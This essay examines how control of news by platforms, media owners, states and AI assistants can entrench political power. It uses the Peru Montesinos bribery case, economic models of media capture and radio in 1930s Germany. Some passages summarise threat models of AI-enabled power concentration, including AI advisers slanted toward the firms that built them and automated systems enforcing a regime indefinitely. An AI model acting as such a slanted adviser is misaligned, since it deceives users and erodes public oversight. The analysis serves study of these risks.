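# Control of public discourse by platforms and states as a route to entrenched power, and the role of AI

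## How control of public discourse works, and who holds it now

Public discourse is the news, argument and conversation through which people form political views and coordinate. Some of it happens face to face, but most political news reaches people through an intermediary such as a newspaper, a broadcaster, a search engine, a social network or, lately, an AI chatbot. The people who own, fund or regulate an intermediary can influence what reaches the public through it, and both governments and private owners have long used this influence.

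The long-term danger is entrenchment, in which elections, courts, protest and other ordinary means of removing people from power stop working. Voters who never hear of a government's failures have little reason to vote it out, and opponents who cannot reach one another struggle to organise.

Platforms and AI assistants have changed this old problem. News organisations now reach much of their audience through platforms, which are services such as Facebook, X, TikTok and search engines that carry other people's content and decide how to show it. Since late 2022, more than a billion people have also begun putting questions to AI assistants, which write their own answers instead of listing other people's pages as a search engine would.

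### One story and six points of control

Suppose a reporter at a regional newspaper learns that the transport minister steered a bridge contract to a brother-in-law's firm. The reporter has records of the bank transfers and two witnesses. Somebody could interfere at six or more points before that evidence reaches voters.

The newspaper's owner can act before anyone else. An owner who also runs a construction company and needs state contracts may kill the story, replace the editor or close the investigations desk. Readers are unlikely to find out unless someone on the staff talks. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) describes owners who accept losses on a media company because they gain more from regulatory favours, state contracts or legal protection.

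If the paper runs the story, the minister's colleagues can target its income and the licence of any broadcaster that repeats the story. The state railway, the lottery and the electricity company all buy advertising and can withdraw it. Nobody has to issue a threat because, as Dragomir points out, editors watch what happens to their peers and adjust. Outsiders can sometimes see the pattern in public accounts, where friendly outlets keep their state advertising and critical ones lose it, but each decision can be explained innocently.

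Media capture is the combined use of these methods by a government or its allies to control nominally independent outlets through ownership, money or regulation. Dragomir identifies four tools: a compliant regulator, a compliant public broadcaster, selective state funding and the takeover of private outlets. Dragomir finds that they tend to accumulate, with the earlier ones making the later ones easier. A country with captured media may still have hundreds of titles on sale, but it lacks reporting that could hurt the people in charge.

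Suppose the bridge story survives all this and readers start sharing the link. The platform can then apply content moderation, which means removing, labelling or demoting posts and accounts under its own rules or the law. Every large platform moderates, partly because advertisers leave places full of obscenity and hate (Zuckerman, 2026, *Civic Information Architecture*). Software flags posts, and people decide the difficult cases. The minister's lawyers might report the article as defamatory, a government agency might demand its removal, or the company might block the link to avoid trouble. Removal is fairly visible, because the person who posted the link can see that it is gone and complain elsewhere, which sometimes brings the story more readers. A company can also remove a whole category of content. When Canada passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to share revenue with publishers,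 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocked all news there, and Zuckerman reports that traffic to Canadian news sites dropped steeply.

Ranking is quieter. A feed algorithm, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, typically starts from a pool of candidate posts, predicts how this particular user will react to each, and adds the predictions up:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(share) + …

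Here each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight that the company sets. In an invented example, the bridge story has a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a share, while a friend's holiday photograph has 30% and 1%. With weights of 1 for clicks and 10 for shares, the story scores 0.6 and the photograph 0.4, so the story appears higher. If the company cuts the weight on shares to 4, the story falls to 0.3, below the photograph at 0.34. The story is still online and its link still works, but far fewer people come across it. Since every user gets a different feed, no reader can tell that something has changed, and researchers need either the company's data or a careful experiment to detect it. In January 2026, TikTok's American business passed to a mostly American group of investors that includes the software company Oracle. Zuckerman describes watchdogs still trying to work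 out whether its recommendations have since moved to the political right.

Governments can also restrict internet access itself, by ordering providers to block a news site or switch off mobile data in a province where people are protesting. Shutdowns are easy to notice, and they harm shops and banks as well as protesters. Courts in democracies also block services. After X refused to suspend accounts that Brazil's Supreme Court had accused of spreading election disinformation, Brazil blocked the whole service until the company removed the accounts and paid a $5 million fine. *Tech Oligarchy Imperils Democratic Information Flows* (Hancock, 2025) discusses this case alongside a private decision. Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service as far as Sevastopol, which meant that one businessman made a decision about a country's wartime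 communications.

Last, a voter who has heard a rumour asks an AI assistant whether the transport minister is corrupt. The company behind the assistant could make it decline to answer, call the matter an unproven allegation, or leave the newspaper out of the sources it searches. The voter gets a single answer in a private conversation, without other headlines alongside it that might contradict it. Crude interference is easy to catch, since anyone can ask the same question and publish the reply. Detecting a slight slant is much harder and requires comparing many answers, because they vary with the wording and from one attempt to the next.

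A company can shape such answers at two main stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a word or sentence in an enormous amount of text, while the training software adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the errors. Whatever is frequent in the text becomes more likely in the output, so a hundred articles repeating the ministry's denial can outweigh one article with the bank records. Governments also produce a lot of text themselves. In post-training, people or other models write and rate sample replies, and further training makes the highly rated kind more probable. The company's guidelines define a good reply on a disputed subject, and a change to them affects every user at once. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in February 2025 that it had reworked its products so that they would no longer "avoid or censor topics". Hancock notes that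 some observers connected this shift with Donald Trump's re-election. After training, a company can still add standing instructions that users do not see, or change which web pages the assistant consults.

A controller who wanted to suppress a scandal without causing another over the suppression would therefore leave the network alone and work through ownership, advertising, ranking or the wording of AI answers.

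### Why there are so few platforms

A large country can support hundreds of newspapers but tends to have only a handful of social networks. The main reason is the network effect, which makes a service more useful to each person as more people join. A network of n users has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the possible connections. Unlike cancelling a newspaper, leaving a social network means losing touch with everyone who stays.

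X offers a fair test of how strong this is, because millions of its users had a strong motive to leave and a free alternative. Many left-leaning users quit after Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in 2022. More left after the 2024 election, when its rival Bluesky briefly topped the download charts. But according to Zuckerman, X has stayed near the top of those charts while Bluesky's growth has slowed, and the traffic estimates Zuckerman cites give X about thirty times Bluesky's volume.

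Data adds to the advantage. Each click gives a feed algorithm a little more data about what holds attention, so the largest service can make the best predictions and keep people longest. Default placement also helps, because most people use whatever is already on the screen. It matters especially for AI assistants, which have a weaker network effect, since one person's chatbot gets only slightly better when a friend uses it too. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) names integration with Google's search engine as an advantage of Gemini, Google's assistant. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (2026) reports that Google is also merging its AI answers and traditional results into a single search experience. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in August 2026, and it had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and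 Canada by 21 October, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). Other companies had released such agents earlier, but few could introduce one to the users of Facebook and Instagram.

### Where people get their news in 2026

Social media and video networks have for the first time become the most widely used source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which draws on an annual survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets. On average, 54% of respondents use them for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps. The lead is small and comes more from the decline of the other two, each down 12 or 13 percentage points since 2020, than from any recent surge in platform use. Social media and video networks are now the main news source for 30% of respondents,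 up from 22% five years earlier, and the only source for 12%.

Facebook is still the largest platform for news, used by 43%. YouTube has 34%, Instagram 26% and TikTok 20%. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Meta (2026) counted an average of 3.64 billion people a day in September across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp.

Chatbots remain a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Among people under 35, the figure is 16%. Weekly use ranges from 4% in the United Kingdom to at least 14% in South Korea, and it did not grow over the year in the United States, France or Germany.

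Many more people use AI assistants for general purposes. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, and the number was still above that in early December. In November 2023 it was 100 million, according to a table in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). ChatGPT's rivals publish monthly totals, which run higher than weekly ones for the same audience. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* gives a billion monthly users for Gemini, more than a billion for Meta's older assistant, Meta AI, as of autumn 2025, and over 100 million for the AI search service Perplexity. Most of these people ask about everyday matters such as homework, code or dinner. But people may not think of a question about tax or immigration as "news", so the 10% probably understates how often assistants handle political subjects.

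Search is also turning into an assistant. A 2025 Pew Research Center study, which Zuckerman cites, tracked the browsing of 900 volunteers and found that only 8% of users who saw an AI summary then clicked a search result. According to data that the Reuters Institute reproduces, Google's traffic to some 2,500 news and other publishing sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025. This makes the paper with the bridge story vulnerable in a second way, because an outlet that has lost a third of its visitors from search is cheaper to buy and needs the state railway's advertising more.

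### Audience and influence

None of these numbers measures what people believe. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* shows how channels with equal ratings can differ in influence. Its example is an imaginary country of 20 million people with two television channels, each with 10 million viewers. The first channel's viewers get no other news, so it alone could hide a story from half the country. Everyone who watches the second also uses at least one other source. The essay proposes measuring "attention share", the fraction of each voter's news that comes from a given source, averaged over all voters. The first channel's attention share is 50% and the second's is about 19%.

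Ordinary competition law can miss control of public discourse because it looks mainly at prices. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the proposed 2017 merger of 21st Century Fox and the British broadcaster Sky posed no threat to consumers on price and met objections only over news plurality.

By the same reasoning, today's platforms have less power than the size of their audiences suggests. Most people who see news on them also see it elsewhere. They are also wary of news on platforms. The Reuters Institute finds that 37% of people trust news in general, 22% trust news on social media and 20% trust answers from chatbots. People who use chatbots for news are disproportionately likely to follow the news closely and consult many outlets, so it is harder to keep a fact from them.

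However, distrust only helps readers against false claims they see, so it doesn't protect them when true ones are left out. In data from around 2017 analysed by the Knight First Amendment Institute, poorer and less educated people relied on fewer sources, so averages can hide a group that one owner could mislead fairly easily.

### Feeds and assistants under one owner

Zuckerman uses "platform power" to mean the control that the owner of a social network, search engine or chatbot has over what users see and share. Until recently, these were separate businesses. Meta now runs Facebook and Instagram along with Meta AI and Muse. Google has YouTube, its search engine, a personalised news feed called Discover, and Gemini. Musk controls both X and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The exception is OpenAI, which has the most popular assistant but no social feed of comparable size.

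It matters when one company owns both a platform and an AI assistant, because people use one source to check another. A user who half-remembers a post about a bridge may ask an assistant whether it is true. If the same company has demoted the post and softened the assistant's answer, the user has lost an independent check. But the three groups compete, and a story suppressed on Instagram can still spread on YouTube or X. Suppressing it on all of them would require either an agreement among the owners or a government able to pressure every one.

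Control at one of these points does not entrench anyone by itself. How close it comes depends on how large the influence is, how long it lasts and what could undo it. The ideal measure of size is the difference between what people believed, or how they voted, and what they would have believed or done without the interference. This is usually given in percentage points (a rise from 40% to 45% is 5 points). A two-point shift can decide a close election but not a landslide. An effect that fades within weeks can still matter if the election takes place in that time, but keeping power for decades requires either a lasting change in belief or a controller who can exert the influence repeatedly. In the minister's case, the remedy might be a rival newspaper, a prosecutor, a change of owner at the platform or the next election. The case is far more serious if the minister's party also appoints the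 prosecutor and licenses the newspaper.

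## The argument that control of discourse can entrench power

If the minister's party survives the bridge scandal, it can appoint the next broadcasting regulator, and the next scandal will be easier to survive. The argument that control of discourse entrenches power rests on feedback of this kind:

1. Whoever controls what people hear can improve their opinion of those in power, or can keep people who already object from learning how many others do.
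2. Better opinions of the government make elections easier to win, and isolated opponents make protests smaller and rarer.
3. The winners use public office to widen their control, through licences, state advertising, friendly takeovers and pressure on platforms.
4. AI makes each of these things cheaper. It may also remove what used to break the loop, such as a ruler's death, comparison with freer countries and the need for many people's cooperation.

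The feedback between electoral victory and media control can level off. Suppose a friendly television channel adds ten points to a government's vote margin, and each victory lets the government acquire more media that adds half as many points as the previous acquisition. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never total more than 20 points, so a government that would otherwise lose by 25 still loses. If each round instead adds as much as the one before, the margin grows until no opposition can overcome it. Past regimes offer some evidence on which pattern is more common. Whether AI could move a country from one pattern to the other is a newer and much more speculative question.

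### Why earlier dictatorships ended

The extreme case is a totalitarian state that never ends, the subject of the economist Bryan Caplan's book chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008). In extracts on Econlib (2005), Caplan begins by noting that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

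Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or an accident, and answers with a dilemma about succession. A regime outlasts its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. If it closes itself off from freer countries, it falls behind them, but to keep up it must let its future leaders see how people there live, which demoralises those leaders. Caplan therefore worries most about any technology that solves the succession problem, and about world government, which would leave no freer countries for comparison. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more.

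That number is a guess, as Caplan more or less admits, and three regimes are weak evidence for a general rule, particularly since a foreign army ended one of them. The dilemma is still useful because it shows what a ruler would have to change. Exposure to freer countries is partly a matter of information. An AI system that translated and summarised foreign engineering papers could, in principle, give a closed state much of the technical benefit of openness without exposing its officials to foreign news.

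### Rule by reputation

Most rulers who manipulate information today have a more modest aim than Stalin's. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes "informational autocracies", regimes that keep power mainly by manipulating what people believe about the regime's competence, with little open violence. Its examples include Vladimir Putin's Russia, Viktor Orbán's Hungary and Alberto Fujimori's Peru. In the paper's data, among dictators who lasted at least five years, the share with more than ten political killings a year fell from 62% of those who took office in the 1980s to 28% of those who took office in the 2000s.

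Guriev and Treisman's theory has three players: a ruler, a small "informed elite" who know whether the ruler is competent, and a public who do not. The public will overthrow a ruler it believes to be incompetent. The elite can warn the public, and the ruler can censor the warnings, pay the elite to keep quiet, or blame foreigners for the country's troubles. All of this uses money that could have raised living standards, and low living standards are evidence of the ruler's incompetence. In an earlier version of the model, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an incompetent dictator can stay in power as long as economic shocks are not too large.

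If the theory is right, educated people in these countries should think less of the government than others do and notice more of the censorship. Guriev and Treisman tested this with Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017, using a completed university-level education as a rough sign of elite membership. In authoritarian states, the highly educated approved less of their leaders than the less educated did, while in the most established democracies they approved more. Where the press was free, both groups rated its freedom similarly. Under heavy censorship, the less educated were up to almost 8 percentage points more likely to call the media free.

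The pattern fits, though graduates may dislike autocrats for reasons unrelated to better information. Guriev and Treisman ruled out general unhappiness, since the same graduates were more satisfied with their lives than other people. The eight-point gap is enough to decide an election, but too small to show that graduates see their leaders very differently from the rest of the public.

Guriev and Treisman argue that some autocrats are popular, so many people have no wish to rebel. Rival theories hold that citizens of autocracies detest their rulers but cannot coordinate against them. Both accounts may be true of different countries, or of different people in one country. The kind of control a ruler needs differs between the two cases, because a popular ruler has to hide bad news, while an unpopular one can let people complain as long as they cannot arrange to meet.

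Guriev and Treisman do not predict permanent rule. A growing economy produces more graduates, and in the formal model in *A theory of informational autocracy*, democracy takes over once there are too many to bribe or censor. A shrinking economy exposes the ruler directly, because people know when they have lost their jobs. Taiwan moved from open dictatorship to informational autocracy and then, in the 1990s, to democracy. Hungarian voters removed Orbán's government in 2026 despite its hold on the media. AI threatens this account because it could lower the cost of silencing each additional graduate. If software can read everyone's messages and answer everyone's questions, a large elite may be hardly more expensive to manage than a small one, though the Gallup data provide no evidence on this point.

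### How AI could close the loop

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without anyone planning it. Governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens and people lose leverage. Losses in one area can then cause losses in another. A company that grows rich from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that make further automation seem natural, and voters who get their views from those media are less likely to object. In this account, public discourse is one of several systems that gradually serve people less well, and censorship plays little part in the process.

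Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers addressing major global problems, gives deliberate interference a larger role. Hadshar worries that a handful of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future, a much broader concern than one party keeping control of one country. They could gain this power by seizing institutions, by becoming so rich that institutions no longer matter, or by "epistemic interference", the erosion of people's ability to see what is happening and coordinate in their own interests.

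Hadshar lists four sources of epistemic interference. Companies and governments may keep their AI work secret, so the public doesn't know what there is to oppose. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. AI advisers may favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody thought carefully about their training. And people with superior AI may run persuasion campaigns aimed at particular individuals, for instance by tailoring an approach to each member of Congress. Only the last always requires someone to set out to deceive. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, two AI companies want to merge in 2032, and worried citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it. The two companies built most of the advisers, which argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

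Hadshar also describes how AI could remove the old limits on how long a regime can last. A strike would not harm a government whose economy ran without workers, and an uprising would have little chance against an automated army. AI systems could keep enforcing a dead dictator's wishes, which is one answer to Caplan's succession problem. A single power that dominated the world would have no rivals to fall behind. These possibilities all assume far more automation, or far more concentrated power, than exists today.

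Hadshar calls epistemic interference the "least well-studied" of the three dynamics and says the list of its sources may include some that should not be there and omit others that should. Hadshar also thinks interference probably would not produce extreme concentration of power on its own, and that it matters mainly because it makes the other two dynamics harder to resist. Researchers have studied the earlier links of the loop for longer, and three economic models make those links precise enough to check.

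### The price of silencing every outlet

How much would the minister have to pay to keep the bridge story out of the news altogether? Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, model a government that can offer each outlet money or favours to suppress a damaging story. The total price is

cost of silence = n × τ × a

where n is the number of outlets with the story, a is the audience revenue that an outlet would earn if it alone published, and τ (tau) is what the government spends to deliver one dollar's worth of benefit. The government buys everyone's silence when this costs less than staying in office is worth to it, and otherwise buys nobody's.

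Suppose a minister wants to keep five outlets from publishing a story. An exclusive is worth $2 million, and each dollar of benefit to an outlet costs the government $1.50 to deliver through padded contracts and other disguises. Each outlet will refuse anything below $2 million, because it would have an exclusive if the other four kept quiet, even though it would earn only $400,000 if all five published. Silencing all five therefore costs 5 × 1.5 × $2 million = $15 million, which a minister who values office at $20 million would pay. With seven outlets the cost rises to $21 million, so the same minister would not pay and the story would come out.

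Ownership affects τ, the transaction cost a government faces in rewarding a media outlet. A state-owned broadcaster is usually easy to reward, and so is a newspaper whose owner also runs a road-building company. An outlet with many small shareholders or a foreign owner is harder to reward. Besley and Prat also point out that a country may have no scandals either because its press is independent enough to deter politicians from misconduct or because its press is too obedient to report it.

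Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found that where the state owned a large part of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where a few owners, private or public, dominated the market, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. This matches their model's prediction, but they warn against reading it as cause and effect. Causation could also run the other way, since leaders who stay in office longer have more time to acquire newspapers.

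Platforms could make it much cheaper for a government to suppress a story. If most readers reach all five outlets through one feed, the government may need only the feed's owner to demote the story, so n falls towards one. a also falls, because a social network earns very little from any single news story. In the model, a story that one outlet publishes reaches every voter, but a feed algorithm can prevent that without silencing any outlet.

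### Montesinos's receipts

Peru offers unusually direct evidence of these prices. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Fujimori in the 1990s, kept receipts for the bribes he paid and filmed the meetings. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used the receipts, contracts and videotapes to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to secure a third term for Fujimori.

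| Whom Montesinos bribed | Typical monthly payment | Approximate monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 (a rough estimate) |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest bribes | over $3 million |

Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month. Channel 2 received $500,000 under a written contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and forbade any mention of election candidates without his written approval. He told associates that he met the channels' owners at 12:30 every day to plan the evening news.

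McMillan and Zoido explain the difference in price much as Besley and Prat would. Fujimori's party was ten votes short of a majority in Congress, and there were 69 opposition members to choose from. Montesinos paid twelve to change sides and another five to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He could replace any politician who asked too much, but he needed every television channel, since a single one that stopped cooperating might expose everything. Television also mattered for coordination. Viewers who learned of a scandal from it also knew that millions of others had heard about it, which gives people some confidence that they won't be protesting alone. The owners' wealth is a simpler explanation for part of the gap, because a few thousand dollars a month would not have interested them.

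The government could coerce broadcasters, but doing so provoked opposition. After Channel 2 began to investigate the intelligence service in 1997, the government stripped the channel's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a compliant judge handed control to shareholders friendlier to the government. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe some months earlier. The affair led to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives.

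The only channel Montesinos did not buy was Channel N, a cable service with only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper whose owners valued its reputation. He may have thought the channel too small to matter, or the owners might have refused. He could probably have afforded it, since his bookkeeper said the intelligence service was receiving $8 million to $9 million in cash a month by 2000.

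Fujimori won his third term in May 2000, in an election widely regarded as rigged. On 14 September an opposition congressman played a stolen tape at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to switch sides. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play down the tape. Channel N showed it over and over, and then the bribed channels began to show it too, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. Montesinos and Fujimori both fled, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan.

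The case supports the model's account of why each outlet can demand so much, but the model simplifies by assuming that one independent outlet informs everybody. If that were always true, Montesinos's payments would have been useless from the start, because several newspapers and magazines criticised the government throughout. For years their reports reached mostly educated and affluent readers and did not bring the government down. A tape eventually did. Kouri claimed that the money was a personal loan, but nobody could explain the tape away. Near-complete control of television helped Fujimori get through an election, but it failed within four months.

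### How many votes an owner could move

Besides keeping stories out of the news, the owner of a media company can campaign for a candidate. In *Media Power*, Prat (2018) calculated an upper bound on how much difference that could make. The calculation starts from a source's attention share, *a*, which is the average fraction of voters' news that the source supplies.

Suppose candidate B would win a share s of the vote if all reporting were fair. A media group with attention share a now throws its weight behind candidate A. In the worst case it wins over that fraction of all voters, and B keeps (1 − a) × s. The race becomes a tie when this equals one half. B's lead under fair reporting would have been 2s − 1, so the largest lead that the group can wipe out is

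power = a / (1 − a)

Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, give an example in which a third of voters watch one television channel and use no other source. The channel's attention share is 1/3, and its power is (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2, or 50 percentage points. It could turn a 75–25 defeat into a draw, since two thirds of 75 is 50. A second channel has as many viewers, but all of them also read a newspaper. Its attention share is 1/6 and its power is 1/5, enough to turn a 60–40 defeat into a draw.

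Few real voters are so gullible. In a milder version, only a fraction ν (nu) of voters take the news at face value, and νa replaces a in the formula. If a quarter of voters do so, the first channel's power drops from 50 points to about 9, which could still swing a race that stood at 54–46.

Kennedy and Prat applied this to a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the average country, the most powerful media organisation had an attention share of about 12% and a worst-case power of 15 points. If a quarter of voters were naive, at least one organisation in every country could close a gap of 2 points. Most of the leading organisations were television companies, but Facebook was among the top three in 14 countries. Facebook writes no news, but Kennedy and Prat count it as a source because whoever sets its algorithm could favour some stories over others. Since then, platforms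 have grown as news sources and television has declined, so the ranking would probably be different today.

The index measures what an owner could do in a single election if every other outlet carried on as before. It doesn't measure whether the owner wants to do it, or what would happen at the following election, by which time rivals may have exposed the campaign and viewers may have left. Two points of help from a broadcaster will not keep a government that relies on them in power through a bad recession.

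### When rulers can choose public opinion

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what a ruling group, or "elite", would do if it could pay to shift public opinion, and what happens as AI lowers the cost. The elite prefers one of two policies and needs at least half the public to support that policy. Getting it is worth H to the elite. Shifting support by a fraction x of the population costs c(x), which rises faster than x because the first people are easier to persuade than later ones.

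If H = 1 and shifting support by x costs kx², a lower k means cheaper persuasion. In the final period, the elite has no future to plan for, so it will pay for a shift only if it costs less than 1. This limits the shift to 1/√k. With k = 25 the limit is 0.2, so the elite will bring support up to one half from any starting point above 0.3. With k = 6.25 persuasion is four times cheaper and the limit is 0.4, so the elite will do this from any starting point above 0.1, and can push through a policy that almost nine in ten people initially oppose.

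In earlier periods, the elite can gain by weakening support for its own policy. Circumstances change, so it doesn't know which policy it will want next, and a public that is firmly on one side will be costly to turn around. Suppose 70% support the policy that the elite wants now, there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next time, and k = 6.25. If it leaves opinion alone, there is a half chance that it will have to move support by 20 points, at an expected cost of 0.125. If it first lowers support to about 63%, the total expected cost is 0.083. Kunievsky shows that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that opinion reaches that split faster when persuasion costs less. An evenly divided public is the easiest to steer, because a small shift in either direction creates a majority.

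The result changes if two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split would make it easy for the next elite to reverse the policy, so the current one may prefer a majority too large for its rival to reverse. With k = 25, that means 70%. Starting from 60%, the extra ten points cost 0.25 and also secure the policy for the next period. There is an even chance that the elite will still want the policy then, so securing it is worth 0.5 if the elite values the future as much as the present. The elite therefore builds the larger majority, and the public becomes more united. With k = 6.25, the safe majority is 90%. The extra thirty points would cost 0.56, more than the benefit, so the elite does not seek them. Below k = 4, not even unanimity would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, expensive persuasion can likewise preserve a consensus, and very cheap persuasion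 brings back the pull towards an even split.

So between well-matched rivals, cheap persuasion makes each side's gains easier to undo, which is close to the opposite of entrenchment. A more basic limitation is that voters in the model decide policies but never who governs. The model assumes either that a single elite rules forever or that two rivals alternate on a fixed timetable. Kunievsky shows how rulers who are already secure might treat public opinion, but doesn't explain how they became secure.

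### Where the loop can fail

Kunievsky assumes that both elites face the same persuasion costs, which is realistic for some tools. An opposition party can rent a language model for the same price as the government, and experiments have found that chatbots can change people's political views. But only the owner of a feed can set its ranking weights, and only the company behind an assistant can change its standing instructions, so control over what people see helps only one side. Hadshar adds that AI companies already use some models that they have not released, so the best tools may not be for sale either. Unequal access therefore supports the argument for entrenchment much more strongly than cheap persuasion does.

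Audiences also resist persuasion. In the example of the television channel, the fall from 50 points to 9 comes entirely from viewers who don't believe what they hear. 80,000 Hours concedes that people's defences may already be good and that there may be a low limit to how persuasive AI can be. But scepticism works best when people know that someone is trying to influence them, and informational autocrats take care to hide it. Distrust can also do harm, because readers who have learned to disbelieve everything will also disbelieve the reporter with the bank records.

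A concentrated media market is weak evidence of entrenchment on its own. The United Kingdom had the most concentrated market of the 36 countries that Kennedy and Prat studied, because so many people there rely on the BBC, yet British voters have since changed their government. Correction has failed only if no court, newspaper, insider or election can still bring it about, and counting media owners cannot establish that.

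Peru's correction depended on luck. Nobody knows how the Kouri tape left Montesinos's office, and without it he might have lasted for years. But his methods also created many chances for exposure, because they required so many people. More than 1,400 Peruvians later faced criminal charges over their part in the network. Montesinos boasted that his staff monitored television around the clock, transcribing broadcasts and timing how long each was for or against the government. Software could now do that work in minutes, without clerks who might talk, and fewer people would have access to the evidence. But the software would also leave records, and someone would still have to be trusted with access to it.

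## Germany, 1929–1989: broadcasting under three regimes

Adolf Hitler gained control of a national radio network when he became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, whereas Montesinos had to bribe Peru's broadcasters one at a time. That evening, the new interior minister had the Nazis' torchlight parade broadcast live. Earlier governments had built the network, partly to protect a fragile democracy. After the war, eastern Germany became a communist dictatorship, but most of its citizens could watch television from the democratic West. Hills and distance cut some places off from radio or television broadcasts, and researchers have used these gaps in reception to estimate how the broadcasts changed political opinion under each regime.

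### How the state acquired the radio

Private regional companies ran the first radio stations in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933. But from 1925 the postal ministry held most of the votes in their umbrella company, the Reichs-Rundfunk-Gesellschaft, according to the historical introduction to Fischer's *Government Guidelines for Radio Broadcasters* (1932). Officials censored political programmes, so most stations kept to entertainment. At the end of the 1920s the government added political news that favoured its own side. Nazi politicians got almost no airtime until the summer of 1932, when a new chancellor, Franz von Papen, let a few of them speak.

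Papen was a conservative nationalist with little support in parliament, and he wanted to control the radio himself. In his guidelines of July 1932, he told stations to shape the political thinking of their listeners and to exclude anything that degraded the Christian faith. In November he forced the regional companies into state ownership, appointed commissioners to monitor every programme and reserved time each day for the government's own messages. He lost office soon afterwards, but the legal changes continued. According to the Deutsches Rundfunkarchiv, the German broadcasting archive, the Hamburg station changed its legal form on 19 January 1933 and the Berlin station did so on 20 January, ten days before Hitler took office.

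The Nazis therefore had little left to seize in broadcasting. The network's chairman resigned on the day Hitler became chancellor, a Nazi official replaced him, and the authorities imprisoned several former managers. Hitler's ministers only had to change the staff of a state company, whereas the Russian state had to take the television channel NTV from a private owner in 2001. The press and the arts, which had many owners, took more work. Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Manipulation of the media in the Nazi era* describes a rush of separate bans, followed in September 1933 by a Reich Chamber of Culture that decided who could work in any cultural field.

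The Weimar system kept Nazis off the air only as long as the ministers in charge wanted them off. Nothing in its design prevented a hostile government from using the same powers, and centralisation made the handover faster.

### Radio and the Nazi vote

At the end of 1932, the Berlin station's area had roughly one registered radio for every nine people, and Hamburg's had one for every ten or eleven. A whole household could share a set, but many families had none. According to DW's *Nazi radio propaganda turns 90*, a receiver could cost more than a month's wage. Radio owners were therefore richer than other Germans, so a simple comparison of how the two groups voted would mostly reflect the difference in wealth.

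Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places by signal strength instead. Signal strength depends on the transmitter's power, its distance and the terrain in between. Suppose two towns have similar incomes, religions and voting histories, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. More people will listen in the other town, for a reason unrelated to their politics. To use invented numbers, if the Nazi vote share then grows by 12 percentage points behind the ridge and by 10 in the town with good reception, the two-point gap is an estimate of radio's effect. Comparing many districts, and adjusting statistically for their remaining differences, makes the estimate fairly reliable.

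While the Weimar government controlled the news, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could receive the radio. By the election of 5 March 1933, the last in which other parties could still compete, Hitler's government had controlled the broadcasts for less than five weeks, and Nazi support grew faster where people could receive them. The transmitters, terrain and listeners were the same, so this reversal is good evidence that the content of the programmes mattered.

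The national results limit how much radio can have mattered. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932, so pro-government radio news slowed their rise but came nowhere near stopping it. Mass unemployment was a far stronger force. In March 1933 the Nazis reached 43.9%, almost 11 points more than in the previous November, but that campaign also included the arrest of Communists, street violence and the closure of opposition newspapers, so radio can account for only part of the gain. Even a small part may have helped them win a majority, because the Nazis and their nationalist allies had just under 52% of the vote. But Hitler was already chancellor and ruling by emergency decree, and it is hard to believe that he would have left office over a result of 49%.

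### Recruits and informers

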